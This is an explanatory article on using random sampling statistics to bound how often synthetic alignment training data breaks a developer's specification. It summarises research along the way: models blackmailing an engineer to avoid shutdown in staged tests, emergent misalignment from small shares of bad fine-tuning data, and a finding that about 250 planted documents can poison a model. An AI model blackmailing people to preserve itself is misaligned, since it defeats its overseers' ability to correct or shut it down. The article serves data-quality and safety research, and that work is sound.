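# Statistical sampling for finding rare rule violations in large synthetic training corpora

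## Synthetic alignment corpora and how they are checked

Synthetic alignment data is text that a language model writes to teach a later model how to behave. AI developers now produce it in bulk, in forms such as conversations in which an assistant handles a hard request well, essays on how the assistant ought to act, and short stories about honest machines. All of it should follow a specification, a document in which the developer sets out how the model should behave. The larger corpora are too big for people to read in full, but people can read a sample and calculate how much they can infer from it about the whole corpus. The statistical methods for this are older than language models, and factory inspectors and financial auditors have long used them. How much a sample can establish depends a good deal on how the model generated the text and what checks the text has already passed.

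### What a specification contains

The two best-known specifications belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is built around a chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority when the company, a software developer and a user want different things. Some of its rules are limits that users cannot lift, but many more set defaults, such as tone, that users can change. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the document also contains example questions, usually with one compliant answer and one violating answer. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer supplies the plan, while the violating answer first raises the ethics of the venture. A reader who did not know the rule would see little wrong with the violating answer, because it is polite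 and conscientious.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives more room to reasons and less to rules. The programmer Simon Willison put its length at over 35,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). Anthropic explains in its announcement, also titled *Claude's new constitution*, that Claude itself uses the document to write several kinds of training data: material that teaches the constitution, conversations to which it might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses.

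A clause is one requirement in a specification that a reader can check a text against. The developers do not claim that their models satisfy every clause. One reason OpenAI gives is that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec. Faulty training data is one way this can happen.

### How a model turns a specification into training data

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe the training methods that the company developed in response. Their most efficient dataset goes by the name "difficult advice". The user, not the AI, faces the ethical dilemma, and the assistant only advises. The pipeline has six steps:

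1. The researchers break the constitution into sections that separate prompts can deal with.
2. Claude invents scenarios in which a user wants help with a hard problem of fairly high stakes, such as arbitrating a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Claude drafts the prompt for each scenario: the user's message and a system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts.
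4. Claude reviews the draft, with some guidance on what makes a prompt good, and rewrites it.
5. Claude answers the prompt, with an extra instruction that pushes the answer towards the constitution.
6. A new instance of Claude reads the whole transcript beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit that section as closely as it can.

The steps near the top branch more than the list shows. Claude derives principles from the constitution, then several types of prompt for each principle, then a scenario for each type. In one transcript, which the researchers picked at random, a power-grid security architect asks how far automated defences should be allowed to act without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, says that the decision belongs with operations staff, leadership and perhaps regulators, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

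Kutasov and colleagues left out each of the two rewriting steps in turn, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the resulting data, and measured how often it misbehaved in three staged temptations: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. The rate was about 1% with the full pipeline. It was 2% without the rewriting of prompts in step 4, a difference within the margin of error, and 19% without the final rewriting in step 6. Step 6 therefore had the larger effect, and in that step a model decides on its own what the constitution requires.

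The same team uses a wider tree for documents than for conversations. Claude lists about a hundred types of document (blog posts, podcast transcripts and so on), splits them into several thousand subtypes, and can write several documents for a subtype in one session so that they differ from each other. A new instance then rewrites each document. A scoring pass rates the documents for consistency with the constitution, and the team filters out those that score poorly. The tree matters for later sampling because a misreading that enters at one subtype can appear in all of that subtype's documents and nowhere else.

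### How large the corpora are

The corpora vary enormously in size, partly because they serve different purposes. *Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's rules to generate preference pairs, each consisting of a question and two answers, one marked as better. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) had a model write ethical dilemmas for its own training. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) adapted the Anthropic pipeline to make small add-ons that steer a finished model. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) used four matched sets of documents, written to differ only in the motives they attribute to people who use AI, from helping others to exploiting them.

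The largest corpus comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), for which six models wrote thousands of documents based on each of 2,671 test questions about AI behaviour. It is a better guide to scale than to compliance, because the documents were based on scenarios rather than a specification, and about half of them show an AI doing the wrong thing on purpose.

| Source | What the models wrote | Amount |
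|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Preference pairs | 277 to 720 pairs for each of ten rule sets |
| Kutasov and colleagues | "Difficult advice" conversations | 3 million tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues | Matched pairs of dilemmas | 7,137 pairs |
| Lowet and Kurzeja | Advice conversations and stories | About 18,000 documents, 45 million tokens |
| Kumar and colleagues | News articles, papers, forum threads and the like | 53,760 documents before selection |
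| Kutasov and colleagues | Documents about the constitution, with some stories | Up to 350 million tokens |
| Tice and colleagues | Documents about AIs behaving well or badly | 14,944,632 documents, about 11 billion tokens |

Training on the 3 million tokens of difficult advice worked as well on the blackmail-style tests as training on 85 million tokens of transcripts modelled on those tests. But for the constitution documents, more text kept helping, up to the largest size the team tried.

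Small fractions of a training set can matter too. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the training tokens. Documents about well-behaved AIs cut the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on questions of the kind the documents covered, while documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%. Kumar and colleagues found that a model's beliefs about its users shifted even when documents about exploitative users made up 1% of the training tokens. The documents in each set were added deliberately and all pushed in the same direction, so scattered errors may well have less effect. But a developer still can't assume that a corpus is safe to train on because only 1% of it breaks the specification.

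### How developers check the data now

These projects usually check a corpus by having a model judge every item. Kutasov and colleagues score each constitution document this way, and Lowet and Kurzeja do the same, using Claude Opus 5 to generate, rewrite and score the items. Zhang and colleagues add a task to the corpus only if it passes three tests, all run by the model that wrote it. Under the task's marking scheme, the reference answer must pass and the example failures must fail. The scheme must also agree with the specification, and the task must be hard enough that the model sometimes gets it wrong.

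A judge of this kind is cheap enough to run on every document, which leaves no sampling error, but the judge itself can still be wrong. If the same model writes and judges the text, a clause it misunderstands will tend to cause errors in both the text and the verdict. Kutasov and colleagues met a similar problem. Before they arrived at difficult advice, they built about 10,000 transcripts resembling the blackmail tests, and a judge model kept only those in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Every transcript showed the right action, yet training on them lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Filtering by the score of a preference model, which rates answers during training, did even worse. The team suspects that this model, much like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising appropriate behaviour in such a setting. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about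 its values brought the rate down to about 3%. The first judge had probably identified the right action correctly, but it had not been asked to check for this reasoning.

Kumar and colleagues document their checks more fully than most. The model Gemma-4-31B-IT wrote all 53,760 documents and then judged each one twice. In one pass, it guessed which motive the document was meant to convey, checked that the document fitted its genre, and looked for "leakage", such as a mention of being AI-generated. In the other pass, it looked for contradictions with a list of background facts. It made a confident but wrong guess about the motive for four documents. The other faults affected between 0.01% and 0.16% of documents in each set.

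A second model from a different developer, Qwen3.5-27B, then repeated the first pass on 500 documents. It agreed with Gemma about the motive and genre of every document, and about leakage in 98.4% of them. The leakage agreement is weak evidence for Gemma's count because Gemma found leakage in only about 0.06% of documents, so a sample of 500 should contain less than one. The models disagreed on eight documents, most of which must be ones that Qwen flagged and Gemma did not. If Qwen was right about all eight, leakage was about 25 times as common as Gemma found, but if Qwen flagged documents too readily, Gemma's figure may be correct. Someone has to read the eight documents to find out, because the agreement rate does not show which model was right.

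A judge that reads one document at a time will miss faults that appear only across documents. In a pilot run, Kumar and colleagues found that a single invented person appeared in more than half of the documents and a single invented institution in about a third, though no individual document was at fault. The team responded by assigning names from a large pool and adding mechanical rules for the whole corpus. For example, no invented full name could appear in more than 0.5% of documents, and no 20-token opening could be used more than three times. The first round of corrections rewrote about 10% of the matched sets, mostly for repeated openings and overused names.

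Human reading is less well documented in published work. The best evidence of it is in the guidance that Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude for improving prompts, which lists faults that someone had evidently found by reading a good deal of earlier output. Too many system prompts began with "You are", and others credited the model with abilities it plainly lacked. Users introduced themselves by name, or explained their situation at greater length than a real person would. Listing faults like this is a sensible way to improve a generator (the model and prompts that produce a corpus). But the list has no counts, so it can't be used to work out how common any of the faults was before or after the changes.

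### An older record of error rates

Makers of language datasets faced the same problem before models wrote the data, and they rarely measured their errors. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) reviews 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Of those that used human annotators, 18% reported an error rate. Of the 293 papers whose labels came from an automatic process, only 16 reported human checking. Ten of those 16 gave error rates, which ranged from 1.4% to 16.6%.

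When authors estimated an error rate from part of a dataset, the median sample was 200 items. Klie and colleagues found no paper that gave a statistical reason for its sample size; authors picked round numbers or round percentages. The median reported error rate was 6%. In a sample of 200, that is 12 errors, which is consistent with a true rate between about 3% and 10%. Klie and colleagues recommend inspecting at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller.

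Estimates of the error rate in TACRED, a dataset that labels the relation between two things named in a sentence, have varied widely. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of around 6.7%. A later team, working from a smaller and biased selection, claimed about 50%. Another team inspected every item and found a rate of 23.9%.

Sample size does not really explain this discrepancy, although Klie and colleagues take it as a lesson about sample size. About 20 errors in 300 items are compatible with a true rate of roughly 4% to 10%. At a true rate of 23.9%, the first inspectors' sample should have contained about 72 errors. Chance does not produce a gap that large, and a sample of 3,000, read in the same way, would presumably have come out near 7% again. More likely, the first inspectors accepted labels that the last team rejected, or the two teams applied different standards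 for what counts as an error.

### Examples, violations and rates

A developer might have a model write a corpus of 10 million examples to a specification of 225 clauses. This corpus would be somewhat smaller than the one Tice and colleagues built. At two minutes per example, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 167 years to read all 10 million.

An example is a single document, conversation or preference pair in the corpus, and it is the unit that reviewers draw and judge. A violation is an example that breaks a clause that applies to it. Auditors would call this a deviation, and quality inspectors would call it a defect.

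A violation has to be defined carefully because alignment corpora contain bad behaviour on purpose. In the data of Wang and colleagues, every preference pair includes an answer that breaks a rule, so that the model can learn to prefer the other one. Such a pair is a violation only if the answer marked as better breaks a clause. Kutasov and colleagues wanted some of their constitution documents to criticise the constitution, as real commentators would, but required any words quoted from Claude to comply with it. A hostile opinion column can therefore be compliant, and even an admiring one is a violation if it shows Claude deceiving a user. Reviewers will still disagree about many cases.

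The violation rate is the share of examples that are violations, either in the whole corpus or in a named part of it. An example that breaks three clauses counts once. The rate can vary greatly with the denominator. Suppose a clause applies to 2,000 of the 10 million examples and all 2,000 break it. The violation rate is then 0.02% in the corpus and 100% among the examples meant to teach the clause.

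A simple random sample is drawn so that every set of examples of the same size is equally likely to be chosen. The developer numbers the examples from 1 to 10 million, uses a random number generator to pick, say, 500 different numbers, and reads only those examples. The first 500 examples in the file are not a suitable sample, because files often keep the order in which a model wrote them, and 500 neighbours may all come from a few subtypes. Examples that an engineer happened to open while fixing something else are also unsuitable.

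### Finding, bounding and estimating

People may check a sample for different purposes, and a design that suits one purpose can be useless for another. Suppose 1,000 of the 10 million examples are violations, a rate of 1 in 10,000.

A developer who wants to find a violation, perhaps to see how the generator goes wrong and repair its prompts, will do better with a targeted search than with random reading. A simple random sample of 500 examples has about a 95% chance of containing no violations. Reviewers can instead search for awkward topics, focus on the clauses most open to misreading, or have a model flag suspicious examples. One confirmed case may be all they need. However, they can't use the results of a targeted search to estimate the corpus's violation rate. If half of 500 flagged examples prove to be violations, that does not mean half the corpus violates the rules. The 50% figure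 for TACRED, which came from a biased selection, shows how far off such an estimate can be.

Bounding the violation rate is a different task from finding violations. The developer first sets a tolerable rate, the highest violation rate it is willing to accept, and then uses a random sample to test whether the true rate is below it. The sample gives an upper bound, which is the highest violation rate still compatible with the sample at a stated confidence, usually 95%. The test can succeed even if the sample contains no violations. The 500 clean examples, which didn't help find violations, do help bound the rate, but they are too few to show that violations are as rare as 1 in 10,000.

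Estimating the violation rate requires the largest sample. A developer who wants to compare two generators, or to predict how many bad examples will remain after a filter, needs the rate itself with a two-sided margin of error, so the sample has to contain a fair number of violations. Klie and colleagues calculate that 456 items are enough to estimate an error rate of 5% to within about two percentage points. That margin is adequate for rates near 5% but useless for rates near 0.01%. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to read 100,000 examples on average to find even ten violations. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes a small fraction of that reading.

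## How many examples must be read to bound a violation rate

To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 examples break the specification, reviewers have to read 2,995 randomly chosen examples without finding a violation. For fewer than 1 in 10,000, they have to read about 30,000. Both numbers come from one short equation, and for a large corpus they hardly depend on its size. Choosing a target rate is harder, because experimental results differ on how many bad examples it takes to change a trained model.

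### A sample with no violations

Suppose a fraction p of the examples in a corpus violate the rules. A randomly drawn example is compliant with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws are all compliant with probability (1 − p)^n. For example, if 100,000 of 10 million examples are violations, p is 1%, and the probability that a reviewer finds no violations in 100 random draws is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

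Longer checks make that kind of luck rarer. By convention, reviewers read enough to push its probability down to 5%, which means solving

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

for n. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). For p = 1% the answer is 298.07, so reviewers have to read 299 examples. If all 299 comply, then either the violation rate is below 1% or the reviewers have had a piece of luck that comes at most one time in twenty.

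Reviewers who have read n examples and found no violations can also solve the equation for p, which gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) on the violation rate. For 500 examples, the bound is 0.6%, so up to about 60,000 of the 10 million examples could still be violations.

The bound is easy to estimate mentally. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so the bound is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. By this rule, a limit of 1% requires reading 300 examples with no violations, and a limit of 0.1% requires 3,000. The exact numbers are slightly smaller. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026), which studies how to check what a search has missed, gives 299 for the 1% limit. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document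 AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) gives 2,995 for the 0.1% limit, for checking how often a detector of AI-written text wrongly flags human writing.

| Tolerable rate | Clean readings needed | Violations this rate allows in 10 million | Reading time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 100,000 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10,000 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 | 1,000 hours (half a working year) |
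| 0.001% | 299,572 | 100 | 10,000 hours (five working years) |

Lowering the limit on the violation rate by a factor of ten requires reading ten times as many examples. One person can do the reading for a limit of 0.1% in two and a half weeks. A team of ten can do it for 0.01% in the same time, but would need half a year for 0.001%. Raising the confidence level adds much less reading. Going from 95% to 99% confidence at a limit of 0.1% increases the sample from 2,995 to 4,603 examples. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every violation they read, but real reviewers miss some.

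### A sample with some violations

One violation in the sample doesn't make the sample useless, but it does raise the bound. The standard method is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which two statisticians published in 1934. Reviewers who have found k violations in n examples ask how high the true rate could be before a result this good, meaning k violations or fewer, became a 5% fluke. That rate is the upper bound. With k = 0 this is the equation above. With k = 1 the equation for the bound q is

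(1 − q)^n + nq(1 − q)^(n−1) = 0.05

where the first term is the chance of finding no violations and the second is the chance of finding exactly one, which could turn up at any of n positions. The equation has no tidy solution, but a computer solves it at once, and for large samples the answer is about 4.74/n. After two violations the bound is about 6.30/n, and after three about 7.75/n.

In a sample of 2,995, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.10% if reviewers find no violations, 0.16% if they find one, and 0.21% if they find two. One violation in 2,995 is an observed rate of 0.03%, so the bound is nearly five times the observed rate. This ratio shrinks as the number of violations grows. With ten violations, the bound is about 17/n, or 1.7 times the observed rate.

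A developer who expects to find a few violations can plan a larger sample. A sample of about 4,740 examples supports a bound of 0.1% if it contains one violation, and a sample of about 6,300 supports the same bound if it contains two. The developer has to choose the size beforehand, though. If someone plans to read 2,995 examples, finds a violation and then reads another 1,745, the corpus has two chances to meet the bound, and the true confidence is below 95% unless the plan allowed for the second look.

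The choice of formula matters more than usual when violations are rare. The interval in most introductory textbooks takes the observed rate and adds a margin proportional to the square root of (observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n). If the observed rate is zero, so is the margin, and 20 clean examples appear to prove that the corpus has no violations. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) strongly advise against this interval for low error rates and recommend the Clopper-Pearson method instead. They use its two-sided form, which puts half of the 5% at each end, so the upper bound after a clean sample is about 3.7/n rather than 3/n. Many software packages return this two-sided interval by default, so two people can report different bounds from the same sample.

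### The meaning of 95% confidence

The 95% confidence level describes the method, not the particular corpus. If reviewers drew many separate samples from the same corpus and computed a bound from each, at least 95% of those bounds would be at or above the true violation rate. The reviewers can't tell whether any one bound is too low.

If a corpus has a violation rate of 0.1% or more, a sample of 2,995 examples will be clean at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that a corpus with a clean sample has a 95% probability of being below 0.1%. Suppose reviewers read 2,995 examples from each of 1,000 corpora, all with violation rates just above 0.1%. About 50 corpora will give clean samples, and the developer will accept them. The method has the 5% error rate it was designed to have, yet every corpus that passed is over the limit. If nearly all the corpora had rates around 0.001% instead, nearly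 all the passes would be correct. How far to trust a pass therefore depends on how good the corpora were to begin with, and the sample contains no information about that.

Mandap and colleagues also point out that further reading can find violations even if the bound is correct. If the true rate is 0.05%, well under the bound, a second sample of 2,995 examples will contain 1.5 violations on average.

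The method is stricter than it needs to be in one respect. Violations come in whole numbers, so the bound can take only certain values, and the statisticians who designed the method chose to err toward a bound that is too high. With 2,995 readings, the lowest possible bound is 0.1%. If a corpus's true rate is below 0.1%, the bound can never be too low, so the real confidence is 100%. Klie and colleagues accept the slightly larger samples this caution requires because approximate methods can recommend samples that are too small.

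### Why corpus size hardly matters

The formula (1 − p)^n treats every draw as if it had the same chance of hitting a violation, which would be exactly right if reviewers put each example back and might read it again. In practice they read each example once. Every compliant example they remove leaves a slightly higher share of violations among the rest, so the next draw has a slightly better chance of finding one. The hypergeometric distribution gives the exact probabilities for this kind of sampling. If M of the N examples are violations, the chance that a sample of n contains none of them is

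(N − M)/N × (N − M − 1)/(N − 1) × ...

with n factors in all. When N is in the millions, taking one example away changes almost nothing, so the factors are all practically equal to 1 − p and the product is practically (1 − p)^n.

Corpus size noticeably affects the number of examples needed only when the corpus is small. To rule out a violation rate of 1% or more in a corpus of 1,000 examples, reviewers need to read 258 and find no violations. The number rises to 294 for a corpus of 10,000, 298 for 100,000, and 299 for 10 million, and is still 299 for 10 billion.

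A fixed percentage is a poor way to choose a sample size, although dataset makers often use one. Reading 1% of a corpus of 10,000 examples means reading 100, which can bound the rate at only about 3%, while 1% of 10 million is 100,000, enough to bound the rate at 0.003%. According to the rule of thumb that Klie and colleagues cite, the simpler formula is safe as long as the sample is less than a tenth of the dataset, or a million examples in a corpus of 10 million. They use the hypergeometric distribution throughout because they work with small batches, where the sample is often a larger share than that.

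Corpus size matters when a developer wants to limit the number of violations rather than their share. If a corpus of N examples contains exactly one violation, a random sample of n examples misses it with probability 1 − n/N. To reduce that probability to 5%, reviewers would have to read 9.5 million of the 10 million examples, so sampling saves little work for showing that there are no violations.

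The required sample shrinks quickly if a few violations are tolerable. A random sample of n examples from a corpus of N misses any given violation with probability 1 − n/N, and misses all m violations with probability at most (1 − n/N)^m. Setting this bound to 5% gives n = N(1 − 0.05^(1/m)), the formula that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use. In a corpus of 10 million, ruling out two or more violations takes 7.8 million examples, all free of violations. Ruling out ten or more takes 2.6 million, and a hundred or more takes about 295,000.

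Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that no procedure can do much better than plain random sampling, even if it uses each reading to choose the next. Their argument compares a corpus of N examples that has no violations with one that is identical except for m violations hidden at random. Until a reviewer opens one of the hidden examples, the two corpora look the same, so any procedure will make the same choices and reach the same verdict in both. A procedure that usually passes the clean corpus and seldom passes the other must read enough to find a hidden violation most of the time. With a 5% risk of each kind of mistake, that takes at least 0.9 × N/m readings on average, while plain random sampling takes about 3 × N/m. A cleverer procedure could therefore save at most about two thirds of the reading.

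This proof applies to procedures whose guarantee must hold no matter where the violations are in the corpus. A targeted search may find violations faster, but if it finds none, the claim that the violation rate is low rests only on the developer's belief about where violations would be.

### Violations that occur in clusters

Violations in generated corpora tend to cluster, as when a misreading causes errors throughout a subtype. The formula (1 − p)^n multiplies probabilities as if the examples were independent, so one might expect it to fail when violations share a cause.

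The bound still holds for a simple random sample from a finished corpus. The corpus is then a fixed file in which each example either is a violation or isn't. The only randomness left is in choosing which examples people read, and that choice doesn't depend on subtype, topic or prompt. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari define their finite-corpus model this way, with the items and their correct labels fixed and only the sample random.

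Suppose the 10 million examples are divided into 1,000 subtypes of 10,000 each, and every example in one subtype is a violation because the generator handled that subtype incorrectly. The violation rate is 0.1%. A simple random sample of 3,000 examples has about a 5% chance of containing no violations, the same as if the 10,000 violations were scattered across the corpus.

Suppose a developer saves effort by picking 30 subtypes at random and reading 100 examples from each. That is also 3,000 readings, and every example in the corpus still has the same chance of selection. But 97% of the time the bad subtype isn't among the 30, so the sample misses it. The developer would then find no violations and, if they applied the rule of three, get an invalid bound of 0.1%. The bound is valid when individual examples are drawn independently of where they sit in the corpus.

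Warnings in the literature about dependence mostly concern this kind of mistake. Klie and colleagues say that for a task such as marking names in text, inspectors should sample whole sentences rather than single marked phrases, because phrases in the same sentence depend on each other. Likewise, in an alignment corpus, a conversation with ten answers counts as one example.

### Why the bound does not cover future output

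Mandap and colleagues warn that shared authorship or a shared "prompt lineage" can invalidate the zero-violation bound. They treat the documents they check as a sample from a wider population, including documents nobody has written yet, and want to know that population's error rate. Their warning therefore doesn't contradict the result for a fixed corpus. It does apply to a developer who wants to know how often the generator will break the specification next month.

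Take the corpus of 1,000 subtypes again, and suppose that reviewers read all 10 million examples and find no violations. They now know that this corpus is clean, but they know much less about the generator. If the generator misinterprets whole subtypes at a time, the 10 million examples count as only 1,000 observations of its behaviour, and the rule of three puts the upper bound on its misinterpretation rate at 3 in 1,000. A second run with 1,000 new subtypes could plausibly contain three bad ones, or 30,000 violations. The effective number of observations may be even smaller if all the subtypes came from a few prompts that one engineer wrote.

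A change to the prompts or the generating model weakens the inference further. Suppose reviewers find two violations, and an engineer repairs the prompt that caused them and regenerates the affected part of the corpus. It would be a mistake to count the old sample, minus its two violations, as a clean sample of the new corpus. It was drawn from the old corpus, and the repair addressed the faults found in the sample but not necessarily those outside it. Under all of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees, people can use what they learn from a sample to improve the system, but they must read new examples to certify the improved system.

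### How many bad examples change a model

Developers can use statistics to work out how many examples they must read to check a given rate, but which rate they should choose depends on how much harm violations do in training. Tice and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues saw effects from documents that made up 1% of the training text, but those documents all pushed the model in the same direction. Other researchers have mixed bad examples into good ones in varying proportions. Most of them study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as harmful medical advice, starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects.

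The lowest proportion with a reported effect is again 1%. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixed wrong medical answers into a set of ordinary instructions and then tested whether the model, under pressure, would contradict facts it otherwise stated correctly. With 1% bad answers, the honesty score fell by 25% from its original level for Qwen2.5-7B and by 8% for Llama 3.1 8B. A separate test of deception gave less clear results. Qwen's deception rate was 21.7% before any of this training, 18.9% after training on good data only, and 22.8% with 2% bad answers. Llama's rate rose clearly only at about 30% bad answers, and at 5% it was lower than with none. These swings suggest that the measurements are noisy by several points, so the 1% figure is better evidence that small proportions can matter than that 1% is a threshold.

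Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, controlled noise more carefully and got a very different result. He trained a model on 6,000 medical answers, varied the share of harmful ones from none to all, and measured how often the model turned down chances to gain more power or resources than its task required. When the model reasoned before answering, he detected no change at any share from 1% to 75%. At 90%, the rate at which it turned down these chances fell by about 9 points. When he switched off reasoning in the same trained models, the rate fell by about 5 points at a 25% share, 15 at 50% and 30 at 75%. The training had changed the model, but reasoning had kept the change out of its answers. With reasoning off, the test could reliably detect only shifts of around 8 points, so it could easily have missed a small effect at a 1% share.

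Some of the change in such experiments may come from the extra training rather than the bad examples. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that 4.5% to 5.9% of coherent responses from models trained on harmless data were misaligned, compared with 4.0% in earlier work that used deliberately bad code. Kaplan avoids this problem by comparing each model with one trained only on correct advice, and Hu and colleagues include a similar control.

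A clean result may also mean that the researchers asked the wrong questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the researchers asked for answers formatted like Python code, 22% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the training data, and some misalignment appeared with 5%. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model answered ordinary questions well, but 8.7% of its replies to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues note that bad examples that enter real training data by accident are diluted with good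 ones in the same way.

Measurements of a model's internal activity may pick up a change that test questions miss. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an activity pattern, linked to a "toxic persona", that grows stronger when as little as 5% of the training data is incorrect.

### Counts and proportions

All these experiments vary the proportion of bad examples, but the number of them seems to matter too. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained models on parts of datasets that each held 5,900 pieces of bad advice, with no good advice mixed in. Training on 1% of a dataset, or 59 examples, had little effect. Training on 5%, or 295 examples, produced about as much misalignment as training on all 5,900. The effect also depended on which examples were used. When the team chose the 5% it had calculated to be most influential,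 up to 60% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with only 20% for another choice of 5%. A violation rate gives each violation the same weight, so two corpora with the same rate could do quite different amounts of damage.

Clean examples often dilute the effect of bad ones, but they can also strengthen it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found situations in which adding clean examples of the same kind made the model learn an unwanted behaviour that it had not learned from the bad examples alone. In one setting, the behaviour appeared once there were about 500 bad examples among 100,000 clean ones. The same proportion of bad examples could have a strong effect in a large training set and none in a small one. Clarke and colleagues also list earlier work in which clean data weakened the effect or left it unchanged, so dilution does not consistently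 help or hurt.

In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to change a model's behaviour, whatever the size of the corpus.

If a developer set the limit at 250 violations in the corpus of 10 million, the tolerable rate would be 1 in 40,000, or 0.0025%. By the rule of three, reviewers would need to read about 3 × 40,000 = 120,000 examples without finding a violation. The exact hypergeometric figure is only slightly lower. The reading would take 4,000 hours, or two years of one person's work, which a company could afford. But a single violation in the sample would raise the requirement to about 190,000 examples. Even if the corpus contained only 100 violations, well below the limit, a sample of 120,000 would be free of violations just 30% of the time.

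### Planted and accidental violations

How relevant the figure of 250 is to accidental violations depends on how similar they are to one another. Someone who plants documents makes them all encourage the same behaviour. Accidental violations in a corpus written to 225 clauses could vary widely, from an overlong answer to a needless lecture about tobacco or a made-up statistic. If 250 violations were spread evenly, there would be about one per clause, and the nearly 10 million compliant examples would contradict each one many times over. These experiments give no evidence that violations this scattered would do noticeable harm.

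But a generator that misunderstands a clause makes the same mistake whenever the clause comes up. The resulting violations share a topic and a direction, much as planted documents do, even if nobody intended them. The fish recipes show how an ordinary topic can come to set off bad behaviour. Models also learn patterns that nobody put into their training data on purpose. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, could reply that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The paper attributes such behaviour to accidental regularities, such as a style of question that appears in the training data mostly alongside one kind of answer. It traced several failures of Tülu 3, whose training data is public, to particular patterns in that data. The individual examples behind such a pattern may be acceptable, so these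 findings don't show how many violations it takes to cause bad behaviour.

The experiments also differ from the running example in ways that could make its risk lower or higher than their results suggest. Most give a small model brief extra training on a few thousand examples, where bad examples probably have more influence than they would among 10 million. Their bad examples are also blatant. Poisonous recipes and dangerous medical advice contradict what the model has otherwise learned about being helpful, while most violations of a specification are much milder. However, standard tests missed the damage in several of these studies, and a developer who trains on a flawed corpus might miss it for the same reason.

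A tolerable rate of 0.1% is probably defensible for mild and scattered violations, although this is a judgement that no experiment here tested directly. It is much too loose for violations that all involve the same mistake. At 0.1% the corpus could contain 10,000 of them, which is 40 times the number of planted documents that changed a model's behaviour and 20 times the number that was enough for Clarke and colleagues. For these violations, a limit set as a count, in the low hundreds at most, and applied separately to each clause or topic makes more sense.

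## Accepting or rejecting a batch from a sample

A developer that has set a limit must still decide whether to train on each batch its generator produces. An upper bound protects the developer from training on bad batches but doesn't account for how many good ones the developer rejects. Factory inspectors control both mistakes with acceptance sampling, in which they check a random sample and accept the whole batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects.

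The method developed in the American telephone industry. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, described an economical way to judge separate batches of a product, and Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, date its main ideas to 1924 and 1927. It became common during the Second World War. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from the US standards agency NIST, the military used it on bullets. Some bullets had to be tested to reduce the risk of failures in battle, but testing all of them would have left none to ship. Some later work cites Dodge's 1943 paper as the origin of the method, but that paper deals with a variant for goods produced continuously.

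Dodge and Romig use the number of defects in a sample only to decide whether the inspector accepts the batch, samples further or inspects every piece, not to estimate the batch's quality. Spencer and Kevan de Lopez (2017) therefore rejected the method in *Item-by-item sampling for promotional purposes*. They wanted to help a company advertise that, with 95% probability, fewer than 5% of its database records were wrong. Such a claim requires an assumption about how probable each error rate was before sampling, which acceptance sampling does not make.

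### Two rates and two risks

To set up a plan, the developer chooses two violation rates, an acceptable rate and a higher rejectable rate. Batches at or below the acceptable rate should nearly always pass, and batches at or above the rejectable rate should nearly always fail. The rejectable rate plays the same role as the tolerable rate in an upper bound. Rates between the two form an indifference zone, where the developer has no strong preference between passing and failing a batch.

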